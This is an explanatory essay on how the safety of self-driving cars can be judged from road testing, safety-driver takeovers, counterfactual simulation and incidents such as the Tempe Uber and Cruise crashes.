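*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only a few beliefs, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets our safety goal". Many priors are consistent with that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test, and reports that confidence as the minimum the evidence supports.

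In their main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the question is how many miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as them. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses it is only just worse than a human driver. Write p for the human fatality rate and g for the goal, both per mile. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is good are:

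odds after the test = odds before the test × e^((p − g) × n)

With these figures, the odds double about every 64 million miles. Engineers who start out 90% confident have odds of 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Engineers who start out only 10% confident have odds of 1 to 9 and need 476 million miles. Because starting confidence changes the required mileage sevenfold, it deserves as much scrutiny as the road test.

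Even with the prior, the method never supports a claim that the car is better than the engineers' original goal, however far it drives. A single death also greatly increases the mileage required. Suppose the 90% confident engineers want to show a fatality rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles. By the same formula, they need roughly 190 million miles if nobody dies. With one death, they need 3.9 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues. After a death, the worst-case assumption is that a car that met the goal would be almost perfect, so even one death is strong evidence that this car did not meet it.

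A safety driver slows all of this down by the same factor as before. If the driver catches 90% of fatal failures, whether or not the car meets its goal, the odds double every 640 million miles instead of every 64 million. The confident engineers then need about 690 million supervised miles, which is more than sceptical engineers would need without a safety driver.

### Why a falling disengagement rate isn't enough

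Because deaths are so rare, some researchers use disengagements instead, which are common enough to show a trend. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, using 51 months of Waymo's published reports. They fitted software reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the pattern of past ones, and corrected the forecasts using the models' earlier errors. They found the approach promising for planning further tests.

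The 2020 paper does not recommend using a forecast of the takeover rate to decide whether a car is safe, partly because the rate itself is a poor measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss dangers, and their ability to spot trouble changes as the software improves. Even an accurate forecast would predict only how often people will take over.

Their other argument would apply even to a perfect measure. The car's safety today depends on its latest update, which may have made it worse even if the overall trend is downward. Suppose necessary takeovers have halved with each of the last three updates, from 16 per 100,000 miles to 8, 4 and 2. A model would predict about 1 for the next version, but suppose that version has a serious new fault and its real rate is 20. The forecast stays at 1 until the first failure, and after 2,000 miles there is still a two-in-three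 chance that none has happened. The first sign of the fault will probably be another takeover if a safety driver is aboard, but it could be a crash if no one is there to take over.

Zhao and colleagues would accept a trend as part of a prior if the company first removed the spurious takeovers, added the missed dangers and showed that its model's very confident predictions had usually been right. They doubt anyone can yet show that each update to a machine-learning system makes it safer.

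In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini thinks it would be "crazy" to treat a car as having no experience at all after a software update. The alternative is to ask how confident engineers are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose they were 90% confident in the car's safety beforehand and then drove 69 million miles without a death. If they are certain that the update did no harm, they need no more miles. If they are 99% sure, they need another 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, they need about 170 million.

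The same method applies when a car moves to a different city, and it can be extended to removing the safety driver. The result then depends on how confident you are that the car will be no worse without the driver, which would mean that the driver causes at least as many crashes as they prevent. Few people would put a safety driver in a test car if they thought that was likely. In the example above, if that confidence is 10% or less, the guaranteed confidence in the driverless car is zero, however many miles the car has driven with a safety driver. The company would then need evidence about the driverless car itself, which it could perhaps gather by releasing a few at a time and watching them closely.

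## How reliable is the human backup?

A safety driver's catch rate depends partly on how reliable the car is. A driver who catches 99% of a car's hazardous failures this year may catch a smaller share next year just because the car has improved. The car makes fewer mistakes, so the driver has less to do, and people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

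In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. Often this means watching the machine and taking over when it fails, a job Bainbridge called "very boring but very responsible".

Even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens, according to the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites. Operators also come to trust a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time, and stop checking it. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

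An operator who does notice a fault may not know enough about the situation to fix it. People who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller hasn't had this preparation, and their manual skills may have faded from disuse. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. She thought engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

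Experiments with automated driving have found lapses similar to those of plant operators, even though safety drivers can see the road and something is usually happening on it. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people monitor the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. The participants' detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. Participants also found the task demanding and stressful, so laziness is a poor explanation for the lapses.

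A follow-up study tested 60 licensed drivers on spotting vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions and were sticking out into their lane. In the first ten minutes they got at best about 88% right, and their accuracy dropped by between 7% and 21% over the 40 minutes (Rice University, 2019). If those drops are relative to the starting level, a driver who began by missing 12% of hazards would end up missing 18% to 30%. With the same car on the same road, the crash rate at the end of the drive would be 1.5 to 2.5 times what it was at the start.

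People also look away more when a car is doing most of the driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, of systems that steer and control speed but need constant supervision. With the system on, drivers were more likely to glance away from the road and to do other things, although their mental workload was about the same as in manual driving.

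A human backup has to correct a failure as well as notice it. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, put 40 people in a driving simulator that used a sound and a dashboard icon to signal that it was handing back control. In 69% of cases the car then drifted out of its lane, although all but one of the participants described their takeover as successful. The average maximum drift was 3 feet at 55 mph and 6.5 feet at 65 mph. Most participants (78%) first accelerated and steered when they took over, but about a third of those later remembered braking. These discrepancies are a reason to check drivers' accounts of a takeover against the car's data.

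None of these figures is a catch rate for professional safety drivers, who have more training and presumably more at stake than volunteers in a simulator. The evidence that performance declines over time is also mixed. Favaro and colleagues did not find that takeovers got worse the longer the automation had been on, though their participants got a warning, while those in the vigilance studies had to find the hazards themselves. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance tasks and those used in driving research, and considered it an open question what vigilance means on real roads. It seems safe to conclude that drivers miss hazards, and that they miss more when they seldom have to intervene, but these studies don't justify using the 88% figure in a safety case.

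### The dangerous middle

If attention falls as the car improves, testing could become more dangerous for a while even though the software is getting better. Koopman and Osyk describe five regions that a system may pass through as it matures:

1. The car fails dangerously every few seconds. The driver should end the test, and the company should not have taken the car onto a public road.
2. It fails fairly often but copes most of the time. The driver stays alert because another failure is probably seconds or minutes away, and the main risks are a wrong response and, eventually, fatigue.
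3. It fails infrequently. The driver loses focus and may respond late or wrongly.
4. It fails very rarely and detects most of its own failures early enough to warn the driver. Even a fairly inattentive driver may then be good enough.
5. It essentially never fails. The driver is there in case that belief is wrong, and it is hard to know how well they would do.

Koopman and Osyk consider the third region the most dangerous, because failures are rare enough to lull the driver but still too common to be safe. They think supervision should probably become stricter as the software goes from immature to moderately mature, and can ease only when the car alone is nearly as safe as an ordinary human driver.

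The curves illustrating this are hypothetical. In one, supervision degrades so much that the test car becomes more dangerous than an ordinary car with a human driver, while in the other, supervision holds up well enough to keep the test safe. Their general shape is plausible given the vigilance research, but a company can't use them to determine which region its car is in.

To test them, a company would need to measure the catch rate at several failure rates, which is hard to do directly. Suppose a car has a hazardous failure once every 100 hours and its drivers miss 1% of these failures. To observe ten misses, the company would need about 1,000 failures, which would take 100,000 hours of driving. At 25 mph that is 2.5 million miles, nearly two-thirds of what all the companies in California drove with safety drivers in the year to November 2024. The software would also have to stay the same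 throughout.

Staging extra failures would be quicker, but it would change how watchful drivers are, which is what we want to measure. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a machine if someone artificially raises its failure rate, and a distrustful driver is presumably more watchful. An easier option is to record how quickly drivers react at each takeover and how long it has been since the last one. If Koopman and Osyk are right, reactions should slow as the gaps get longer. Someone would also have to search the recordings for dangerous errors that the driver didn't react to, since these never appear in a takeover log.

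### A better car with the same record

If hazardous failures fall tenfold while the share the driver misses rises from 1% to 10%, the supervised crash rate stays exactly where it was. The figures below are invented, but they show how a car might move through the middle regions:

| Hazardous failures per million miles | Share the driver misses | Crashes per million miles with the driver | Crashes per million miles without |
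| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 30 | 8% | 2.4 | 30 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 1 |

Between the first row and the third, the car alone becomes ten times safer, but the supervised crash rate doesn't change. In the second row, the car alone is more than three times safer than in the first, yet it crashes more than twice as often with the driver aboard. The supervised crash rate rises whenever the share of failures the driver misses grows by a larger factor than the car's failure rate falls. This effect is limited, because a driver who already misses 10% of failures can get at most ten times worse. Once the driver misses every failure, any further improvement in the car must lower the supervised crash rate.

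A takeover log would show the improvement, since the car in the first row would need 99 necessary takeovers per million miles and the car in the third only 9. But the log overstates progress if drivers are also becoming less attentive. From the first row to the last, failures fall by a factor of 100, while necessary takeovers fall from 99 to 0.7, a factor of about 140. To measure the drop in failures correctly, the company has to add crashes to the takeovers, and a small fleet may not have had any crashes yet.

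Differences between backup drivers can mislead in the same way. Suppose two companies test identical cars that have 50 hazardous failures per million miles. One company's drivers miss 1% of these failures, and the other's miss 5%. The first will report 0.5 crashes per million miles and the second 2.5. The first company tests more safely, but its cars are no more ready to drive alone.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

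The best-documented failure of a human backup happened in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The car was a modified Volvo with one safety driver aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and this timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

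| Seconds before impact | The automated driving system | The safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone is |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object; the software treats it as stationary | Looking down |
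| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and between predicting no movement and movement along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Switches to a bicycle fully in the car's path; it is too late to steer around it, and a one-second suppression of braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
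| 0.2 | Suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the history of her movements and treated her as a newly detected object. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

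Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave no warning when the second began. After that second, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

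All of this left emergencies mainly to the driver. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

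The vigilance research, which describes a gradual loss of focus, explains this only in part. The driver started a television show before leaving the depot, and the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes since the last disengagement. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. This fits her experience with the car, as she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Either this combination of faults had never come up on those trips, or it had come up only when the driver braked in time.

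Uber had meanwhile weakened its supervision. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. Uber told investigators that the tablet made recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB agreed that the tablet was simpler, but pointed out that the driver now had to look away from the road to use it, and that the second person had been an extra pair of eyes and a reminder to pay attention. General Motors' Cruise unit used two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019).

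Cameras in the cars could have revealed the problem, but Uber rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a driver. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. Nobody can calculate a violation rate from that count, because Uber kept records only of the checks that found something. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

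The fleet's earlier record gave little hint of any of this and would have directed concern towards other people's driving. In the 18 months before, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two more a passer-by vandalised it while it was stopped. In one of the other two, the test car hit a bent bollard. In the other, it hit a parked car after its driver had swerved to avoid oncoming traffic.

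### Can better supervision keep the catch rate high?

A company could reply that Tempe shows what happens when supervision is bad, and that a well-run programme can keep its drivers alert. Philip Koopman largely agrees in *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, written after the NTSB's investigation. He blames a broken safety culture and argues that anyone supervising a system that works most of the time can be expected to grow complacent, so if the company fired one driver, the next would slip into the same habits. He thinks training and careful selection can help, but the company also has to monitor its drivers continually and act on what it finds.

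Uber tried most of this when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two people back in each car, gave them at least 30 hours of new training, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept the cars to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB judged that the second person and the camera began to address the earlier failures of oversight, but it based this on good practice, without a measurement of how often the human backup caught the car's errors.

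The evidence that training alone makes a human backup reliable is weak. Before the Tempe crash, Uber gave its drivers three weeks of training, including closed-course exercises with motorised dummies as jaywalking pedestrians. The driver had passed and knew how the system worked, but the training did not give her a reason to look at the road on her 74th trip.

Driver monitoring is more promising because it works during the drive and might have caught a driver watching television. It is less clear how well it detects subtler lapses. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports tests of four algorithms that used glances and data such as speed and steering to detect distraction. The algorithms identified the driver's state correctly only about half the time when there was no distraction, and one fell to 30% when distraction was high. Checking only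 whether the driver's eyes are on the road is easier, but people can look at the road without taking it in, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs.

A second person in the car helps less than they would if the two people's lapses were independent, because both share the same boredom and the same reasons to trust the car, and they may be talking to each other. If each person misses 10% of failures and their lapses are independent, both will miss only 1%, but if the second person misses half of what the first one misses, the crew misses 5%. The second person may also be busy recording events, and if they have no controls, they have to shout and hope that the driver reacts in time.

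Some experimental evidence suggests that slower driving helps the human backup. Participants in the study by Favaro and colleagues drifted about half as far at 55 mph as at 65 mph, and lower speeds also leave more time to react. But a safety record from driving at 25 mph on a one-mile loop is poor evidence of how safe a car will be when it later drives at 45 mph across a city.

Companies should use these measures where they work, because they protect people on the road, even though a better crew makes the crash record less informative about the car.

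A steady catch rate would still be useful, even if nobody knew its exact value. If drivers caught the same share of each kind of failure from one software version to the next, a tenfold fall in crashes from one kind of failure would mean a tenfold fall in failures of that kind. To rely on this, a company would have to show that its drivers were as alert in the tenth uneventful month as in the first.

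## Can simulation show what would have happened without the driver?

Companies use counterfactual simulation to judge whether a takeover was necessary. They replay the event on a computer to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. If the replays are accurate, the company can work out how often the car would crash without a driver to take over.

Waymo was the first company to publish the results of such replays for millions of miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix with a safety driver in 2019, and 65,000 miles they drove without one between January 2019 and September 2020. It includes every contact with another object, however light, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

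### How Waymo replayed a takeover

Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows down for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so the driver takes over and speeds up again. To replay this, Waymo put a simulated car where the real one had been just before the takeover, moving at the same speed, and fed the recorded sensor data to the driving software. In the replay, the car keeps slowing.

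Waymo then checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. In this example it might, because the driver behind never had to brake in the recording. That driver would probably have braked if the Waymo car had kept slowing, so an overlap doesn't necessarily mean a crash. When Waymo found an overlap, it replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how they would have reacted, including a response time and limits on how hard they could brake or swerve. If the two still touched, Waymo counted a simulated contact and estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

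The published replays used the software version the car was running at the time. Waymo could have rerun the 2019 takeovers with its latest version, but engineers had already used those takeovers to improve the software, so the results would have looked too good.

### What the replays added to the record

Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts. Waymo also replayed the takeovers in simulation without the driver's intervention, and 27 of them ended in contact, while more than 99.9% ended without any.

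One of the real contacts involved a driverless car, which leaves 19 in the supervised record, or about 3.1 per million miles. Adding the 27 simulated contacts gives 46, or about 7.5 per million miles. So if the replays are right, predicting how the cars would do alone from the supervised record would have underestimated their contacts by a factor of 2.4.

On these figures, the safety drivers prevented 59% of contacts. That is below the catch rates of 90% or more in the earlier examples, but it measures something different. Nearly all the contacts involved a mistake by another road user, and a safety driver can do little to prevent another driver from rear-ending the car at a red light.

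The replays also changed the mix of contacts:

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The totals are 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones, not 20 and 27, because Schwall and colleagues moved two real contacts into the simulated column. In both cases the safety driver had taken over before the impact, and the collision was somewhat worse when replayed without the takeover. Using the real outcome would have given the software credit for what the driver did. By the same logic, they should also have removed any real contact that a driver's takeover caused, as in the Mountain View motorcycle crash, but they kept all 20 in the count.

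In 15 of the 16 rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In 11 of the 15 angled contacts, another vehicle failed to give way, which an alert safety driver can often see coming. In the other four, someone tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right. In all four, the safety driver took over and avoided a collision, but the simulated car went ahead with the turn.

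The supervised record alone would have made angled collisions look rare and other drivers' tailgating look like the main problem. According to the simulated replays, the same cars without safety drivers would have had 15 angled collisions and been hit from behind 15 times.

The safety drivers also seem to have been better at preventing the more dangerous contacts. Schwall and colleagues put 17 of the 47 contacts in a class with at least a 10% chance of injury, and one of these involved the driverless car. Only three to five of the other 16 actually happened, depending on how severe the two reclassified contacts were. Removing the driver would therefore have multiplied the number of these more serious contacts by three to five, compared with 2.4 for contacts overall. None of the 47 was expected to cause severe injuries, and Schwall and colleagues say 6.1 million miles is too few to measure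 how often crashes that severe happen.

### Too few driverless miles to check

The obvious way to check the replays is to remove the driver and count contacts. Waymo had one contact in 65,000 driverless miles, compared with the about half a contact you would expect at a rate of 46 in 6.1 million miles.

That fits the prediction, but it could also fit if the replays were badly wrong. If safety drivers made no difference, the expected number of contacts would be 0.2, and the chance of at least one would still be 18%. Waymo would have needed about 1.5 million driverless miles to have a good chance of telling the two rates apart.

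The contact also provides little evidence of whether the replays were right about the angled collisions that Waymo's safety drivers prevented. Another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind as it was slowing down, and the safety drivers had rarely prevented contacts of that kind. The expected number of angled contacts in 65,000 miles was only 0.16.

Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, which is plenty to measure how often contacts happen. But it drove nearly all of those miles with later software than the 2019 cars had, and in more cities, so they can't be used to confirm what the 2019 cars would have done.

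### How the replays could be wrong

If 27 simulated contacts came from fewer than 0.1% of takeovers, Waymo's safety drivers must have taken over more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles. That count includes every switch out of automated driving. Under California's narrower rule, Waymo reported about one disengagement every 13,000 miles that year.

With that many takeovers, if the replays wrongly cleared even one in a thousand, they missed at least 27 contacts, as many as they found. Most takeovers were probably routine and couldn't have ended in a crash, so the risk of error is concentrated in a much smaller number of difficult cases, where the result depends most on how other people would have reacted.

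Waymo based its reaction models on published research and calibrated them with data from real crashes and near-crashes, but the models were proprietary, so outsiders couldn't test them. They were also deterministic, so each always produced the same response to the same situation. In 100 replays where a following driver has to brake within 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision, a model that always brakes after one second would predict no collisions. But if one real driver in ten is looking at a phone and takes longer than 1.5 seconds, about ten of the 100 would have crashed.

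The models can also err in the other direction. In the simulated head-on collision, someone was driving the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph, because Waymo assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. The assumption was reasonable and unfavourable to Waymo, but a different one might have removed the contact from the count. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error and suggest giving each replay a probability of contact instead of a yes or no.

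The replays cover only the few seconds after a takeover, when other road users have little time to do anything surprising. This works well if the safety driver waits until the last moment. Replays are less reliable with a cautious driver, who may intervene ten seconds before a possible collision, because the simulation then has to predict ten seconds of everyone's behaviour. The recorded sensor data also become less useful over time, because they show the road from the path the driver took, which may be behind a lorry that the simulated car would already have passed.

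Replaying takeovers can't reveal dangerous errors that the safety driver didn't react to, but other Waymo tests can. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company also runs software against old driving logs, including those with no takeover. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes a third approach, which tests whether the car can avoid collisions in conflicts that other road users cause.

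Schwall and colleagues also counted only contacts, so a simulated car that stopped in the middle of a junction added nothing to the total unless someone hit it.

### Newer ways to build and check a simulation

A company cannot observe what would have happened without a particular takeover, but it can test its simulator on moments when nobody took over, because it knows how those ended. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes such a test for a self-driving car on public roads, covering events such as junctions, bends and stops. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the log and then let the software drive for eight more. The results correlated highly with the real drive on measures such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and its distance from the nearest road user.

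This is encouraging but leaves two problems. A simulator that always overstates clearance by 20 centimetres would correlate perfectly with reality and still miss some collisions. Also, moments without a takeover are mostly easy, so a simulator can do well on them and still perform badly in the situations that made a driver intervene.

Researchers have also improved the models of human reactions. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, write that earlier models each covered only particular situations or parts of the response. Their model, from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, covers when drivers respond, whether they brake or steer, and how hard. They tuned it by hand on two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car swerving across. They then tested it, with the same settings, on a third,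 in which a car failed to give way at a junction, and report that it closely reproduced how people behaved in driving simulators.

The 2020 paper lacked that kind of test on an unseen situation. The situation tested, failure to give way, also led to most of Waymo's simulated angled contacts. However, the test assumed that the other vehicle would not respond to the driver's actions. In real conflicts, both people may brake, or both may swerve the same way.

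A newer type of simulator, called a world model, uses AI to generate video of how a traffic scene might continue. Waymo introduced one in February 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026). World models can produce far more varied scenes than older simulators, but they learn from recorded driving, in which human drivers prevented most of the crashes that would otherwise have happened.

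*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports a test of two publicly released world models on 100 real crashes. The researchers gave each model the opening frames, starting between half a second and two seconds before impact, and the path of the car carrying the camera. The models often generated a future without a collision, partly because human drivers had kept crashes out of the training data. A company that used such a model to replay takeovers could therefore conclude that its safety drivers had been unnecessary. The researchers' own model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, predicted collisions more faithfully and seldom invented them in routine driving.

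World models can also omit things that happened in the event they are replaying. Say a car pulled out of a side street just after the safety driver braked. A replay without the braking should still include that car, but a world model given only the seconds before the takeover has no information about it. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured this in a conventional simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action and see the true outcome.

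Zhang and colleagues tested two world models on 186 cases, scoring each 0 if the event vanished from the generated video and 1 if the video fully reproduced it. The models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, depending on the model and the measure, and between 0.64 and 0.70 when they were also given the footage of what really happened next. Waymo's 2020 method was less exposed to this problem because it kept other people's recorded movements unless the paths overlapped. The higher scores cover only one second of driving, with other vehicles following fixed scripts, so they don't show how people would have reacted, which is the harder question.

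Researchers still disagree about what makes a simulation realistic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes matching the statistics of real traffic from producing plausible reactions when the automated car does something new. Replaying a takeover requires plausible reactions, and a simulator could match the statistics without producing them. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They warn that realistic content alone does not show that a car that passes in simulation would also pass on the road.

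Waymo still uses counterfactual simulation, but as one input among many. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) list twelve criteria that the company considers before it approves new software. One is a predicted collision rate, which combines real and simulated collisions and is compared with a human benchmark. Another covers improper stops and cars that staff have to retrieve. They don't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how much a favourable simulation result counts towards approval. They expect the company to check its predictions against what happens after release, and to release new software gradually so that it can catch wrong predictions early.

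## What goes wrong only after the driver has left?

Replaying a takeover on a computer covers only the next few seconds, and some failures take longer to develop. A driverless car that has made a mistake still has to detect it, stop somewhere sensible, get help if it can't continue, and keep out of the way of any fire engine that arrives. Safety drivers do most of this without thinking, so a company can finish its supervised tests without ever seeing the car do it alone.

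### After the first mistake

Suppose a test car stops behind a double-parked lorry and can't find a way round. The safety driver waits a few seconds, steers past and switches the system back on. With nobody aboard, the car might reverse and try again, sit there for forty minutes, edge out into oncoming traffic, or call for remote help and get a wrong answer. The test shows that the car got stuck, but not what it would have done next, because the driver took over.

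If the driver always steps in when the car gets into trouble, more supervised miles can't show how the car would do by itself. Let r be the share of these episodes that the car would handle badly alone. The company has not seen a single episode through to the end, so r could be anything from zero to one. By the rule of three, showing that r is below 1% takes about 300 episodes that all end well without anyone stepping in. If the car gets into trouble once every 2,500 miles, that means 750,000 miles without a driver's help. California's 50,000 driverless test miles would contain about 20 episodes, and even if all 20 went well, r could still be as high as 14%.

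The company may not know how often its drivers rescue a stuck car. Waymo's safety drivers around Phoenix took over at least once every 226 miles in 2019, probably for routine reasons most of the time. But if one in a hundred of those takeovers rescued a stuck car, a fleet that got stuck at the same rate and drove 4 million miles a week would need rescuing about 180 times a week. Waymo gave roughly that weekly mileage in a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey.

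### Blocked streets

San Francisco was among the first cities to deal with stopped cars that had nobody inside to move them. At about 4 a.m. one night in April 2022, a fire engine on its way to a fire reached a garbage truck stopped in one lane and a driverless Cruise car stopped in the other. The car had pulled over, as drivers are supposed to, but left too little room for the engine, which could pass only after the garbage truck's driver moved the truck. City officials told the state's Public Utilities Commission that the incident had slowed the response to a fire in which people were hurt.

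Cruise's software probably had this weakness while the company still used safety drivers. A safety driver would have backed up a few metres, leaving no crash to log. A simulation that counts contacts would not have revealed the problem either. Supervised testing could have revealed it only if someone had reviewed every encounter with an emergency vehicle and asked whether the car would have cleared the way by itself.

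Another incident, in August 2023, would have been much harder to find that way. About ten driverless Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district one evening and blocked traffic. Cruise said that a music festival across town had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its connection to the cars. Safety drivers would have driven the cars away when the connection was lost.

Driverless cars still block streets three years later. The Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) appeared alongside reports of a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance after a fatal shooting outside an Austin bar, and of a Nashville police officer who had to move one out of a junction. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that gridlocked robotaxis in San Francisco needed towing on 4 July 2026. That month, the head of the National Highway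 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, gave companies until the end of the month to stop their cars interfering with first responders.

California now counts immobilisations. Since July 2026, its emergency officials can also order a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes. This should help keep cars from driving into a fire scene, but a car that is already stuck there can't leave.

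### Cruise, 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

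According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull out of traffic, which is a sensible response to a side collision and the one its engineers had designed.

The first impact would have been hard for many drivers to avoid. A safety driver would easily have prevented the second movement, because a person who has just felt the car hit someone keeps the car stopped and gets out to look. Supervised testing would have exposed the fault only if the car had hit a pedestrian and the driver had then sat still and let it carry on.

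The fault was therefore probably in the software before the driver left, unless Cruise introduced it in a later update. Removing the driver exposed it, but only after Cruise's fleet had covered about 5 million driverless miles. The company estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. No plausible road test, supervised or not, would have found the fault. Engineers could have found it with a dummy on a test track, or in a simulation that kept running after the impact. The replays that Waymo published in 2020 would not have been enough, because they did not cover what the car would do after the impact.

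After a Waymo crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, a person took part in the decision to move the car, which Cruise's software had made alone. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph but hit a child, who fell and then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost at once. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The decision was also easier than in the Cruise crash, because the child had already walked clear of the car.

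### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. NHTSA learned of it from a news report and opened an investigation covering about 2,000 cars. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists no crashes or injuries, so this failure would not have appeared in a crash record.

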